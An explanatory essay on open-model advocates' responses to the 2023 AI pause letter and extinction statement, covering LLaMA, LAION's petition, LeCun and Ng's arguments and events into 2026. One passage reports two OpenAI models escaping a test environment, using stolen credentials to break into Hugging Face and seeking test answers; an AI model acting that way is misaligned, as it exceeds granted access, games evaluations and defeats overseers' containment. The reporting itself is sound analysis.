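# How open-model advocates responded to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

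## What did the pause letter and the extinction statement claim, and who were the open-model advocates?

The pause letter and the extinction statement were public appeals about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), published in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published the letter in March. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that month. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

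Thousands of researchers, executives and public figures signed the pause letter or the extinction statement. Many people objected, including open-model advocates, who wanted anyone to be able to download, run and change capable AI models. Some of these advocates called the danger a fantasy, hype or a pretext for shutting out competitors. Others argued in detail that openness is the safer course. How well these responses answered the letter and the statement depends on their contents, and both documents are short enough to examine closely.

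### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, though most readers first saw it about a week later. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories did not help write the letter and learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

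The letter's main demand was that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer; if the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute said it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but in the FAQ the institute proposed using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The institute described the developers it had in mind as "a very small pool of actors".

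The pause letter's signature count varies by date. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, gave over 1,100 on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief issued on 12 April, gave over 20,000. The most reliable dated count is 27,565, from a PDF the institute made on 5 May 2023. A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* of more than 30,000, and the letter's web page has since shown 31,810. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* does not fit this series, because it gave a figure of more than 30,000 in the letter's first days.

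Some of the early signatures were forged. The letter spread on social media before the institute was ready, and impostors signed as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and later one of the best-known opponents of both texts. LeCun announced on Twitter that he did not support the letter. Aguirre confirmed to Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that signatures from Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that the institute had removed them. Altman's name later reappeared on the list. The institute then stopped displaying new names until its checks could catch up. It maintained that it had directly verified the prominent signatures near the top. Although the forgeries gave critics an easy early target, nobody has shown that they account for more than a small share of the later totals.

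### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". It gives no argument for this claim. In a short preface, the center explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared the concern.

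More than 300 people had signed the extinction statement at release, CIO Dive reported. The Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had verified signatories by email or personal contact, so this list was more reliable at release than the pause letter's. It included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the third laureate, LeCun, did not sign. The center itself noted in the press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. Nobody from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, had signed at release either.

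### Seven claims

Between them the two texts make seven claims. The first five come from the pause letter, the last two from the extinction statement.

1. Advanced AI may bring profound risks to society and humanity, including loss of control: a situation in which AI systems pursue ends that people did not intend and cannot stop.
2. The makers of the most powerful systems cannot "understand, predict, or reliably control" them.
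3. AI laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build and release such systems.
4. Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 should stop for at least six months, by government moratorium if necessary.
5. New oversight is needed. The institute's list has regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks that help to trace leaked models, audits and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes.
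6. There is a real risk that AI will cause human extinction.
7. Reducing that risk should be a global priority beside pandemics and nuclear war.

Claims 1, 2, 3 and 6 are about how things are or may turn out, while claims 4, 5 and 7 are about what to do. A critic can refute one of the seven without refuting the others, and several well-known people held only some of them. The clearest example is Altman, who endorsed claims 6 and 7 but, according to Fortune (2023), had criticized the pause letter over claim 4, saying it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

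The pause letter does not use the word "extinction". The institute came closest when it asked questions such as whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" or build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". These questions suggest a danger without committing anyone to a probability. The extinction statement does not mention a pause, a race between laboratories or GPT-4.

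Neither text gives a mechanism, a date or a likelihood. The reasoning behind claim 1 is in the pause letter's references, which include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Russell's *Human Compatible*. The extinction statement gives no references for claim 6. The institute's April brief cites one piece of evidence that bears on it, a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts. Nearly half of them put at least a 10% chance on a long-run effect as bad as extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The survey shows that experts were worried, but not whether their worry was justified. The institute was also more open about its uncertainty than the letter's tone suggests. In the FAQ, it assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems competitive with the best humans at almost any task, is possible and may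 come sooner than many expected, but conceded that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this".

### Open weights and the LLaMA leak

A trained language model stores what it has learned in a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights on servers it controls. Customers send text in and get text back, so the company can refuse requests, fix faults and cut off abusive users. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download, run and modify, even if the developer does not publish the training data and code.

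The most important thing users can do with a model's weights is modify the model. CyberScoop explained that they can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their own choosing) for any purpose. A hospital could adapt a model to medical notes without sending patient data to an outside firm, and a researcher could look inside it for the cause of a bias. A fraudster could also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Once people have downloaded copies of the weights, the developer cannot recall them.

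Open models stopped being a specialist matter in early 2023 because of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 24 February 2023) announced four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta had kept the models small so that people without a data centre could study them. Researchers had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case, and the licence allowed only noncommercial use.

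About a week later, a member of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the files. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its policy of sharing with researchers and sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, cautioned users against uploading the weights.

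The requests did little to stop the spread. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one user ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook. Another programmer, who maintained that he had downloaded his copy legitimately, turned that version into a chatbot for the chat service Discord, where users prompted it to produce hate speech. None of this was catastrophic, but it gave both camps an example, within a month of the pause letter, of a capable model that its maker could not take back. Hobbyists were using it for both useful and offensive purposes on hardware they could buy or rent.

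On 6 June, US senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have foreseen the LLaMA leak and seemed to have made no meaningful risk assessment. As an example of the risk, they said that LLaMA wrote a note in the voice of somebody's son asking for money to get out of trouble, a request ChatGPT declined. They granted that open models let a wider community find and repair faults and help to keep a few corporations from controlling the field, but concluded that, for the time being, companies could control and correct centralised models better. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that supporters of open-source AI saw the letter as a threat.

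### Why claim 5 worried supporters of open models

Neither text mentions open models. The pause would have applied to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, regardless of who trained it or what they did with the weights afterwards. No openly available model came close to GPT-4 in March 2023, so the pause would have stopped few if any open projects then under way.

Claim 5 was different once the institute spelled it out in *Policymaking in the Pause*, which has a section on preventing and tracking model leaks that uses LLaMA as its example. The institute recommended that governments require watermarks in AI models. A developer would hide an identifying mark in the weights, or train the model to respond in a recognizable way to certain inputs, and could then take legal action against anyone who passed a copy on. This measure is meant for models whose makers want to keep them secret,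 and it would not stop anyone from publishing weights deliberately. Still, a supporter of open release could see that the institute regarded the free circulation of a model like LLaMA as a "lab leak", the brief's own term.

The Future of Life Institute's other recommendations would have had more practical effect. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify a system before deployment if it was general-purpose, if its developer had used a great deal of computing power, or if its intended use could affect people's rights or wellbeing. Any one of these conditions was enough, so a small general-purpose language model from a volunteer group would have needed a certificate just as GPT-4 would. The institute suggested modelling the scheme on the European Union's draft AI Act, under which high-risk systems need a fresh assessment after any substantial modification. People modify open-weight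 models constantly, and the ability to do so is much of the models' appeal.

The institute also wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable for resulting harms, meaning liable even if they had taken reasonable care. A non-profit that publishes weights would then be liable for what strangers did with them, but unlike OpenAI, it can't monitor its users or afford to insure itself.

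The brief's proposal on computing power would have affected this group less. Governments would grant access to large amounts of specialised hardware only after a risk assessment, and the institute expected frontier training to stay out of reach of "all but the best-resourced players" anyway. So the fear was reasonable, but it concerned a detail of claim 5, in a brief that most signatories of the pause letter had not signed.

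Talk of licensing, which would require developers to get official permission to train or release certain models, sharpened the dispute. Neither text proposed it. The proposal came from Altman, who told a Senate subcommittee in May that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability, as Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'* reported. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted him calling for a new agency that could also revoke licences. Revoking a licence works on a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it doesn't remove copies other people have already downloaded, so a regulator that wanted revocation to work would have reason to refuse open release from the start. In June, the day after the letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Hawley's office published *Hawley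 Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, which went further than Altman by proposing licences for work on generative AI models without specifying a capability threshold.

The Future of Life Institute also moved in this direction. In October 2023 it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in an open letter titled "AI Licensing for a Better Future", and in later recommendations to the Senate it asked for thorough testing of advanced systems with open weights. Open-model supporters who had suspected in April that claim 5 would lead to rules for them were right. Still, an argument against licensing applies most directly to Altman's testimony and Hawley's principles. It applies only indirectly to the pause letter and hardly at all to the extinction statement.

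### The advocates, and the critics who stood near them

The open-model advocates were the people and organisations that argued publicly in 2023 for releasing capable models openly, or against rules that would prevent it. LeCun was the most prominent scientist among them. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's Brain research team and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, was the most prominent teacher. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the free course provider fast.ai, wrote the most detailed essay, and Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the most combative one. The organisations included LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data and answered the pause letter with its own petition; Hugging Face, several of whose staff spoke up; and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which gathered signatures that October for a joint statement in favour of openness.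 The advocates' views on regulation ranged from near-total hostility to support for a good deal of it.

Researchers in AI ethics, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, raised some of the same objections as open-model advocates and are often lumped in with them. The institute cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models first in the pause letter, and they were furious about it. Like many open-model advocates, they accused the institute of hype. But they had criticised the rush to ever larger models since 2020, and Gebru complained in the Vice article that the letter did nothing about the harms of GPT-4. She wanted more done about existing systems, which is close to the opposite of what Andreessen wanted.

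The ethics critics and the open-model advocates overlapped, however. Sasha Luccioni, who worked at Hugging Face, called the letter "misdirection" and asked instead for transparency about training data and laws on where companies may use language models. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agreed with the ethics critics that present harms were being neglected, and with the open-model advocates that the hype would lead companies to lock their models down further. Narayanan, Howard and the philosopher Seth Lazar wrote a joint reply to the extinction statement.

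### A divided camp

Supporters of open models did not all take the same view of the two texts. The table gives the positions of some of the people already named and of three others whose views on the texts differed from what their views on open models would suggest. "Not listed" means that the person's name does not appear in the organisers' published selection of prominent signatories, which is weaker evidence of opposition than a refusal to sign.

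| Person | Connection with open models | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emad Mostaque | Head of Stability AI, which released open image models | Signed | Signed |
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder of EleutherAI, which released open language models | Signed | Signed |
| Bruce Schneier | Security expert; later signed Mozilla's statement | Not listed | Signed, then regretted it |
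| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Did not sign; forged signature removed | Did not sign |
| Andrew Ng, Jeremy Howard, Marc Andreessen | Advocates of open release | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sam Altman | None; head of OpenAI, which kept GPT-4 closed | Did not sign; forged signatures | Signed |

Mostaque signed both texts, so he does not fit a division between open developers and doom-sayers. His company had released Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download, and he presented the company as the truly open rival to OpenAI. His support for the pause letter was lukewarm. The institute's April brief quotes him urging companies to set commercial priorities aside "and take a pause for the good of everyone", but on Twitter he wrote that the letter had some interesting things in it and that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea". His signature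 on the pause letter is therefore decent evidence that he took claim 1 seriously, but poor evidence that he held claim 4.

Leahy had moved further from EleutherAI's original project, a volunteer effort to build open counterparts to OpenAI's models. By 2023 he was running Conjecture, an AI safety company, and he signed the pause letter in that role. The Decoder also listed him among the signatories of the extinction statement.

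On 1 June, two days after the extinction statement came out, Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, deserving about the same effort, and had paid little attention to the word "extinction". Of the seven claims, he had meant to endorse claim 7, but headlines linked him to claim 6. His misreading shows that 300 people who sign the same sentence need not share the same belief. Although he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements, he signed Mozilla's in October.

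## Why did open-model advocates oppose a six-month pause, and what did they propose instead?

LAION, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng all opposed claim 4, the pause letter's demand for a halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4. On 29 March 2023, the day most people first heard of the letter, LAION published a petition with an alternative, asking governments to keep AI research moving and to pay for much more of it. Nine days later, LeCun and Ng spoke on YouTube, mostly about why they thought a pause was a bad idea.

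### A CERN for open models

In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to build an international supercomputing centre. They modelled the proposal on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The centre would have at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used to train large models. Researchers would run it, and elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.

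Hahn's *Open-source AI* reported that JUWELS, one of Europe's biggest supercomputers, had about 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips. LAION was asking for roughly 25 times as many. Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific director, led a research group at the Jülich centre that houses JUWELS. He told Hahn that even machines of this kind were too small to match the large industrial laboratories.

LAION wanted the centre to produce open models of GPT-4's class that could handle text, images, sound, video and program code. It also wanted researchers to see the training data, which they cannot do when a company offers a model only through its servers. Small firms and public bodies could then adapt the models without handing over their data. Christoph Schuhmann, a Hamburg computer science teacher and LAION co-founder, thought that enough information was already public to copy GPT-4. He reasoned that LLaMA was trained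 on about 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so OpenAI had perhaps used ten times as many, probably with a design that splits a model into specialised parts. Jitsev agreed about the design but called the rest speculation.

The petition's well-known supporters included the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli and Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face. David Ha, the head of strategy at Stability AI, also backed it, although his chief executive, Mostaque, had signed the pause letter. The petition had collected 3,627 signatures when it closed on 28 June, according to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), a small fraction of the pause letter's total. The site lists the petition as failed and never submitted by LAION, but the timeline on the same page shows a submission on 1 June.

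LAION had nonetheless found a gap in the pause letter. The institute had asked for new regulators and for public money for safety research, but it had not asked governments to acquire any ability to train large models themselves. In Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), Alek Tarkowski, who advocates publicly funded digital infrastructure, argued that states should build an alternative to commercial AI as well as regulate it. That is a good argument for LAION's laboratory but not against a pause, since a government could plan a supercomputer while enforcing a six-month halt.

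### Would a pause have moved research into the dark?

LAION objected to the pause directly in only a few lines. It called slowing down "understandable but untenable", because companies and states would keep making advances "in the dark" while public researchers lost their ability to check the safety of advanced systems. In a harsher text on openPetition, LAION called the pause "misguided" and warned that it could favour "potentially malicious" actors working underground.

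Open-model advocates seem to have reasoned that a pause would stop only those who complied with it. A government can easily stop universities and volunteer groups because they work in the open, often on state-owned machines, but a company or an army can train a model in its own data centre and tell nobody. After six months, the secret projects would know more, and the people who might have caught their mistakes would have fallen further behind.

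But the pause would not have applied to those people. The Future of Life Institute proposed using training compute as the measure, so only the largest runs would have stopped, and Jitsev himself complained that public researchers had no machines capable of such runs. LAION could have continued work on OpenAssistant, the open chatbot it released that April. It could even have tried to copy GPT-4, because the institute wanted to stop only the training of more powerful systems.

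A pause might have helped open models. Hahn mentioned that people at Anthropic expected that nobody would be able to catch the best-funded companies from 2025 or 2026. Anyone who believed this and wanted open models to compete should have welcomed a six-month pause for the leaders. The work was also fairly secretive already. OpenAI had left GPT-4's size, training data and architecture out of its technical report, which is one of the reasons LAION wanted an open copy.

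LAION was wrong about which researchers a pause would have stopped, but right to doubt that anyone could police one. The institute wanted a verifiable pause, but in March 2023 no government could check whether a company was secretly training a large model. The institute replied in the FAQ that six months was too short for foreign states or anyone else to catch up, but it gave no evidence.

### Security levels and open release

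LAION, though accused of ignoring safety, accepted that some AI research is dangerous. Its petition called for safety laboratories with "well-defined security levels, akin to those used in biological research labs", where leading experts would carry out high-risk work under rules set by democratic institutions. These experts would study developments that scientists broadly agreed would do serious harm, and prepare countermeasures.

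Security levels like those in biology labs fit badly with the rest of the plan, though. Biologists use them to keep dangerous material inside the building, whereas LAION wanted to publish its models, and a laboratory can't contain a model once people have copied its weights. In the petition, LAION promised that the results of the safety research would be open to everyone, but included no rule on whether the weights of a dangerous model would be.

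LAION could reconcile open release with its security levels by having experts test each new model in a secure laboratory and releasing the weights only if the model passed. If a model failed, the experts could publish their findings but withhold the weights. Someone would then need the authority to refuse a release, and the models most likely to fail would be the most capable ones, which LAION most wanted to take out of corporate hands. The public laboratory would end up withholding those models much as OpenAI does, though with better supervision. If LAION intended to release every model regardless of the test results, the security levels would not protect anyone outside the laboratory.

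The condition of "broad scientific consensus" adds a further difficulty, because in spring 2023 even Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether advanced AI was dangerous. A laboratory that restricted only what scientists agreed was dangerous would have restricted very little.

### Regulate products, leave research alone

VentureBeat reported that thousands of people watched Ng and LeCun's 7 April broadcast, "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". Both men thought it implausible that AI would escape and overpower humanity, and Ng called the fear a form of hype. They also made policy arguments that did not depend entirely on this view.

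LeCun opened by comparing the pause to "a new wave of obscurantism". He was happy for governments to regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but he saw no point in regulating research and development, because that would only reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology safer. An audience member asked what would justify a pause. LeCun answered that if a small trial of a product did real harm, its maker should stop deploying it, but that would still be no reason to ban AI research. Early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and people added these as the need became clear.

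This is a sensible general rule for technology but a weak reply to the pause letter, partly because LeCun undermined it himself. Later in the conversation he said that OpenAI's current work was no longer research but product development, and that it was fair to ask whether to stop product development. The institute was asking a handful of companies to halt exactly this kind of work, so by his own classification the pause would hardly have affected research.

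The other weakness of regulating products is that it doesn't cover systems a company hasn't released, which took three years to become clear. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026. They reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a new product. OpenAI described the other as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. A regulator with authority only over products would have had no say over the prototype when it did this damage.

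Ng made two more points that were good arguments for closed models. He said society could stop a harmful system fairly quickly because governments can make companies shut down their servers. That works for ChatGPT but not for the leaked LLaMA, whose release Ng praised in the same broadcast. He also recommended rolling new technology out in a limited way, watching for harm and fixing it. OpenAI can do that with a model on its own servers, but people who publish weights can't fix the copies others have already downloaded.

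### What six months would have cost

Ng's most concrete worry was about lost benefits. He thought a pause would do real harm because GPT-4 was already helping people build tools for education, health care and coaching, and a better model would improve all of them. (VentureBeat credited the remark to LeCun, but Ng made it.) He preferred to work harder on safety while development continued, and pointed out that models trained to follow instructions were much less toxic than the raw language models of a few years earlier.

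He gave no estimate of the loss, but the terms of the pause would have limited it. Nobody proposed withdrawing GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute said in the letter that it wanted developers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. The pause would have delayed any improvements from GPT-4's successor by at least six months. Some people might have suffered from that delay, for instance if a better model would have helped doctors. Weighing that harm against the risk requires some estimate of the risk, which Ng put at practically nothing.

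Ng also argued that six months was too short to matter. He thought AGI might be 30 or 50 years away and could not see how a half-year pause at the beginning would help. LeCun compared safety work at this stage to designing seat belts for a car that nobody had invented. If Ng was right about the dates, he could consistently call a pause both harmful and trivial, because it would delay the immediate benefits of a better chatbot while doing almost nothing to help control a machine built in the 2070s.

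The institute assumed earlier dates for AGI than Ng did. Even so, it conceded in the FAQ that its proposals on oversight would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would get companies to coordinate and create the political will for the rest. Some of the dangers in the letter, such as a flood of machine-made propaganda, did not require AGI, so Ng's 50-year timeline did not apply to them.

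Three years later, many of the people building AI systems expected timelines much closer to the institute's. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees, says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself. LeCun still disagrees. He told a United Nations audience in 2026 that human-level intelligence would take much longer than two or three years to arrive (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). But that is a much weaker claim than the assumption of several decades in Ng's calculation.

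### Printing presses and monkey viruses

LeCun's best-remembered argument compared AI to the printing press. The Catholic Church resisted the press, he said, because it feared that the press would destroy society. In a sense it did, since people read the Bible for themselves, and the Reformation and a couple of centuries of religious wars followed in Europe. But so did the Enlightenment, modern science and democracy. The Ottoman Empire kept the press out and, he said, became an intellectual backwater. LeCun saw no reason to stop AI because he believed it amplifies human intelligence, as the press did.

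Even if one accepts this history, the comparison does not fit the pause letter well. The Ottoman authorities kept a finished technology from their subjects for a very long time, whereas the institute asked a few firms to wait before building the next model and left existing models available. LeCun also assumed that AI systems, like printing presses, do only what their owners choose, but claim 1 is that they may pursue ends nobody chose. And he mentioned two centuries of religious war only in passing, though they seem to be a reason for taking precautions.

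The pause would not have restricted who could use a model, so the printing-press comparison works better against limits on access. LeCun has since used it that way. In 2026, US government restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models for several weeks. At a trade fair in Paris, LeCun compared the American ban to banning the printing press. TechCentral.ie quoted him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". At the United Nations, he called attempts to keep AI from the public on security grounds "medieval obscurantism".

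Ng responded to a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which he said many of the people who wrote the letter had invoked. Biologists had learned to splice genes from different organisms together, worried about what they might create, and stopped some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules at the conference in Asilomar, California. The conference appears in the letter's FAQ, but not in the letter itself, as proof that a pause can work: scientists banned certain experiments, set rules for others, and biotechnology flourished. The letter cites the "Asilomar AI Principles", a later document named after the same place, and lists human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous, among technologies that society has paused.

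Ng agreed that Asilomar had been a good idea but thought AI was different. The biologists were working with things like monkey viruses, and a new disease could escape and infect people. Not even the most powerful government can switch a pathogen off. Ng saw no comparable route to disaster for AI, because a system would have to outwit billions of people who did not want it to hurt them.

In the broadcast, Ng accepted the principle behind the letter. He thought the biologists were right to stop over a possible harm, even though no engineered disease had broken out by 1975. Under LeCun's rule of acting only on demonstrated harm, they should have carried on. Ng's position implies that a pause is reasonable whenever there is a plausible path to an irreversible catastrophe, so his disagreement with the institute is mainly about whether AI creates one. If it did, his other objections, about lost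 benefits and competition, would matter little.

The breach at Hugging Face has some bearing on this, because models escaped from their test environment and Ng had seen no realistic risk of that. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and nothing about it suggests a system that could resist billions of people. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that he was not surprised that a model told to hack did so, and that going from there to human extinction was a very big step. He is right about the size of the step. However, the biologists at Asilomar were mostly concerned with the more modest problem of keeping experiments inside the laboratory, which OpenAI had just failed to do.

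In September 2026, the Korean physicist Oh also discussed Asilomar, alongside nuclear arms control, in *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?* He was unsure that either approach would work for AI. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but data centres are far smaller and mostly belong to private companies. This is a better objection to the comparison than Ng's because it holds even if the danger is real.

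### Was a pause unworkable?

Ng also argued that a pause was unworkable. He thought companies and countries were competing too hard to slow down voluntarily, and that it would be terrible policy for governments to halt by law a technology they did not fully understand. The institute agreed about the competition. It wrote in its FAQ that the companies might like a pause but feel pressure to keep going, and that a public promise by all of them would relieve that pressure, but Ng expected nobody to make such a promise.

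His forecast was correct in 2023, when the leading companies did not agree to stop and no government made them. This is only modest evidence that a pause was impossible, because no government tried to impose one.

In October 2025 the institute went further, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. In a poll released alongside the statement, about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence at least until it was proven safe. The policy analyst Dean Ball complained, much as Ng had, that the organisers had not explained how such a ban would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people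 need to agree on a goal before anyone will work out the details.

In the summer of 2026, some companies did stop parts of their work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, and it held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and stopped some riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

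These pauses show that a company in this race can pause, but not that the 2023 proposal would have worked. Each company stopped alone, after something had gone wrong, and decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. The institute had asked all the key developers to stop together, before an accident, in a way that outsiders could check.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but does not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to did not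 want a pause, only the option of one.

The signatories agreed with Ng that competition makes a voluntary halt nearly impossible, but they treated this as a problem for engineers and diplomats to solve, while he had treated it as a reason to drop the subject. Ball, for example, was working at OpenAI by July 2026, and he signed. In comments collected by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he explained that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to know how to carry one out. By one count in the same post, the signatories made up about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

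Governments have so far given Ng more support than the companies have. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. President Trump blamed such warnings on "very negative forces", and China's foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026). Earlier in the year, US government restrictions had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for weeks and delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, with few published rules, Nolan reported. So a government can halt releases, though the way this was done makes Ng's low opinion of the idea look reasonable. Nobody has yet tried to halt training.

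### What open-model advocates were asking for in 2026

Supporters of open models did not oppose *Pacing the Frontier* as they had the pause letter. Four days before it appeared, 235 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, had signed a letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read that letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on such models in the United States. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. OpenAI later signed the open-weights letter and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two positions are consistent because an agreement on how fast to train the most powerful models need not determine who may download the others.

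On *ModelTalk*, Lambert doubted that anyone could measure where the frontier is, which a pacing agreement would require, but he still preferred pacing to a pause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more hostile. He said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity had no scientific basis, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 속도조절론 ‘세기의 논쟁’* (2026).

LeCun has returned to something close to LAION's proposal. He is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, an effort to train a large open model across many countries. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) described the method, called federated learning, in October. Each partner trains on its own data without sharing it. LeCun explained at the United Nations that the partners exchange the model's parameters and use them to build a common model that anyone can adapt. He said he had been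 promoting the idea for almost three years and had failed to persuade Meta's leaders before he left the company.

Tapestry's partners bring their own machines, so it doesn't need the 100,000-chip facility, the part of LAION's plan that governments were least likely to pay for. It also has no single owner who could be told to pause, so a future pacing agreement would have to involve every partner that supplies computing power. LAION had proposed secure laboratories for dangerous work, but LeCun called the dangers "very widely overstated" in his speech and did not describe any testing of the shared model before partners took copies.

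## What arguments lay behind calling AI takeover a fantasy, and do they hold?

Ng and LeCun saw a pause as almost entirely harmful because neither believed in the danger that worried the Future of Life Institute. In their April broadcast, Ng set aside "speculative worries about AGI, evil sentient killer robots" in favour of harms he considered real, such as bias. On 13 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, LeCun told a press event in Paris that the idea of AI gravely threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he did not expect them to take over.

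LeCun and Ng supported these labels with arguments, a few of which LeCun had been making since 2019. He held that machines have no drive to dominate, that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would give it good objectives, and that nobody can make a machine safe before it exists. Ng said he had never heard a believable account of how AI could cause extinction. Both men also trusted people to notice a dangerous system and switch it off. These arguments address claims 1 and 6, about loss of control and extinction.

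### No drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short piece for Scientific American, made the case that a takeover would need a motive machines lack. Anthony Zador is a neuroscientist, and much of the piece is about animals. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
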